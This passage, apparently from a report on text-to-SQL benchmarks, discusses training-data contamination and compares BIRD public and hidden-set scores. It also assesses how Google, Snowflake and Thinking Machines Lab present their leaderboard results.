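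Performance on a different benchmark would be better evidence of general progress. ReFoRCE scored 62.9% on Spider 2.0 but 11.4% on BEAVER. BEAVER's longer queries probably explain part of the drop, but it still suggests that a company shouldn't expect a system to do as well on its own data as on a leaderboard.

### Contamination

A language model's training data may include a benchmark's databases, questions or gold queries, which researchers call contamination. If only the databases were included, the model has learned the tables and perhaps what the codes mean, but it still has to write the queries. A model that has memorised the gold query can be right without understanding the question.

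Sometimes the overlap between training data and benchmark questions is deliberate and public. Zhu and Choi note that the training data for Arctic-R1, a text-to-SQL model from the database company Snowflake, included Spider's development set. The model's score on that set would therefore be weak evidence of how well it answers new questions, though its results on other benchmarks could still be informative. Lei and colleagues have asked teams not to train on the gold queries they released for Spider 2.0, but they cannot enforce this for models that companies train on web text.

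Contamination from the web is harder to measure. *LuthorSQL* tested for remembered answers, but the result was inconclusive. BIRD's leaderboard allows a rougher check, because it lists scores on both the public development set and the hidden test set. If memorisation were a large part of a system's score, the system should score higher on the public set than on the hidden one.

| System | Date | Public set | Hidden set | Difference (points) |
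|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | February 2023 | 34.35% | 36.47% | +2.12 |
| GPT-4 | July 2023 | 46.35% | 54.89% | +8.54 |
| DAIL-SQL + GPT-4 | November 2023 | 54.76% | 57.41% | +2.65 |
| CHESS | May 2024 | 65.00% | 66.69% | +1.69 |
| Distillery + GPT-4o | July 2024 | 67.21% | 71.83% | +4.62 |

All five systems scored higher on the hidden set than on the public one. The gap also didn't shrink steadily, as it should have if newer models had memorised more and more of the public set. This is moderately good evidence that memorisation didn't cause the rise in BIRD scores up to mid-2024. It can't rule out a small effect, because the hidden questions may be easier, and the maintainers' corrections in September 2023 raised scores on the public set. It also doesn't apply to models trained after mid-2024, because copies of the public questions have had more time to get into their training data.

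A hidden test set is the strongest protection against memorised answers, but outsiders can't check it for mistakes. If a system calls a commercial model over the internet, the hidden questions pass through the model provider's servers. Rewriting public queries, as Lei and colleagues did for Spider 2.0, protects against models that have memorised the originals, but this protection weakened once they published the new questions and results. LiveSQLBench's regular releases avoid this problem, as long as researchers test a model on a release newer than the model's training data.

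Paraphrased questions can help detect contamination, since a model that has memorised the original wording may fail when the wording changes. But the 10 points that the LLaMA model lost on paraphrases could also mean that it handles unfamiliar wording badly. To tell which, researchers could paraphrase questions that the model can't have seen, and if the loss is just as large, memorisation isn't the cause.

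### What AI companies conclude from the scores

Companies mostly report these benchmarks when they launch a product for querying data. Google Cloud presented its 76.13% on BIRD's single-model track as "an advancement in the model's core ability to generate SQL". The track is better evidence for this than the main leaderboard, because it limits how much other software can help the model. But Google had also trained the model for the task, and a model can gain points on BIRD by learning the annotators' habits. Zhu and Choi found that training Kimi-K2.6 on BIRD's original data lowered its score against corrected answers. Google hasn't published enough about Gemini-SQL2 for outsiders to tell how much learning such habits contributed to its 80.04%.

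Snowflake announced that the largest version of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 had the highest execution accuracy on BIRD of any open or proprietary model, and that its models also did well on other benchmarks. The results on the other benchmarks are better evidence of general ability, provided that Snowflake didn't train on those benchmarks. Ranking first on BIRD is less informative because the leading systems' scores are often so close that errors in the benchmark could explain the differences.

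Thinking Machines Lab presents ReViSQL-K2.6 as evidence that training a model works better than building software around it. Zhu and colleagues report that it was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on the corrected questions, at 12% to 15% of their cost. It also scored about 10 points higher than the untrained Kimi-K2.6, which is good evidence that the training helped. The comparison with multi-step systems is weaker evidence, because those systems ran on GPT-5.2 or smaller models. A fair test would run one of them on the untrained Kimi-K2.6. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the same group's Qwen3-235B model reached 55.58% by writing 128 queries per question and choosing among them. That was higher than several agents that used larger models, but 35 points below the top of the leaderboard.
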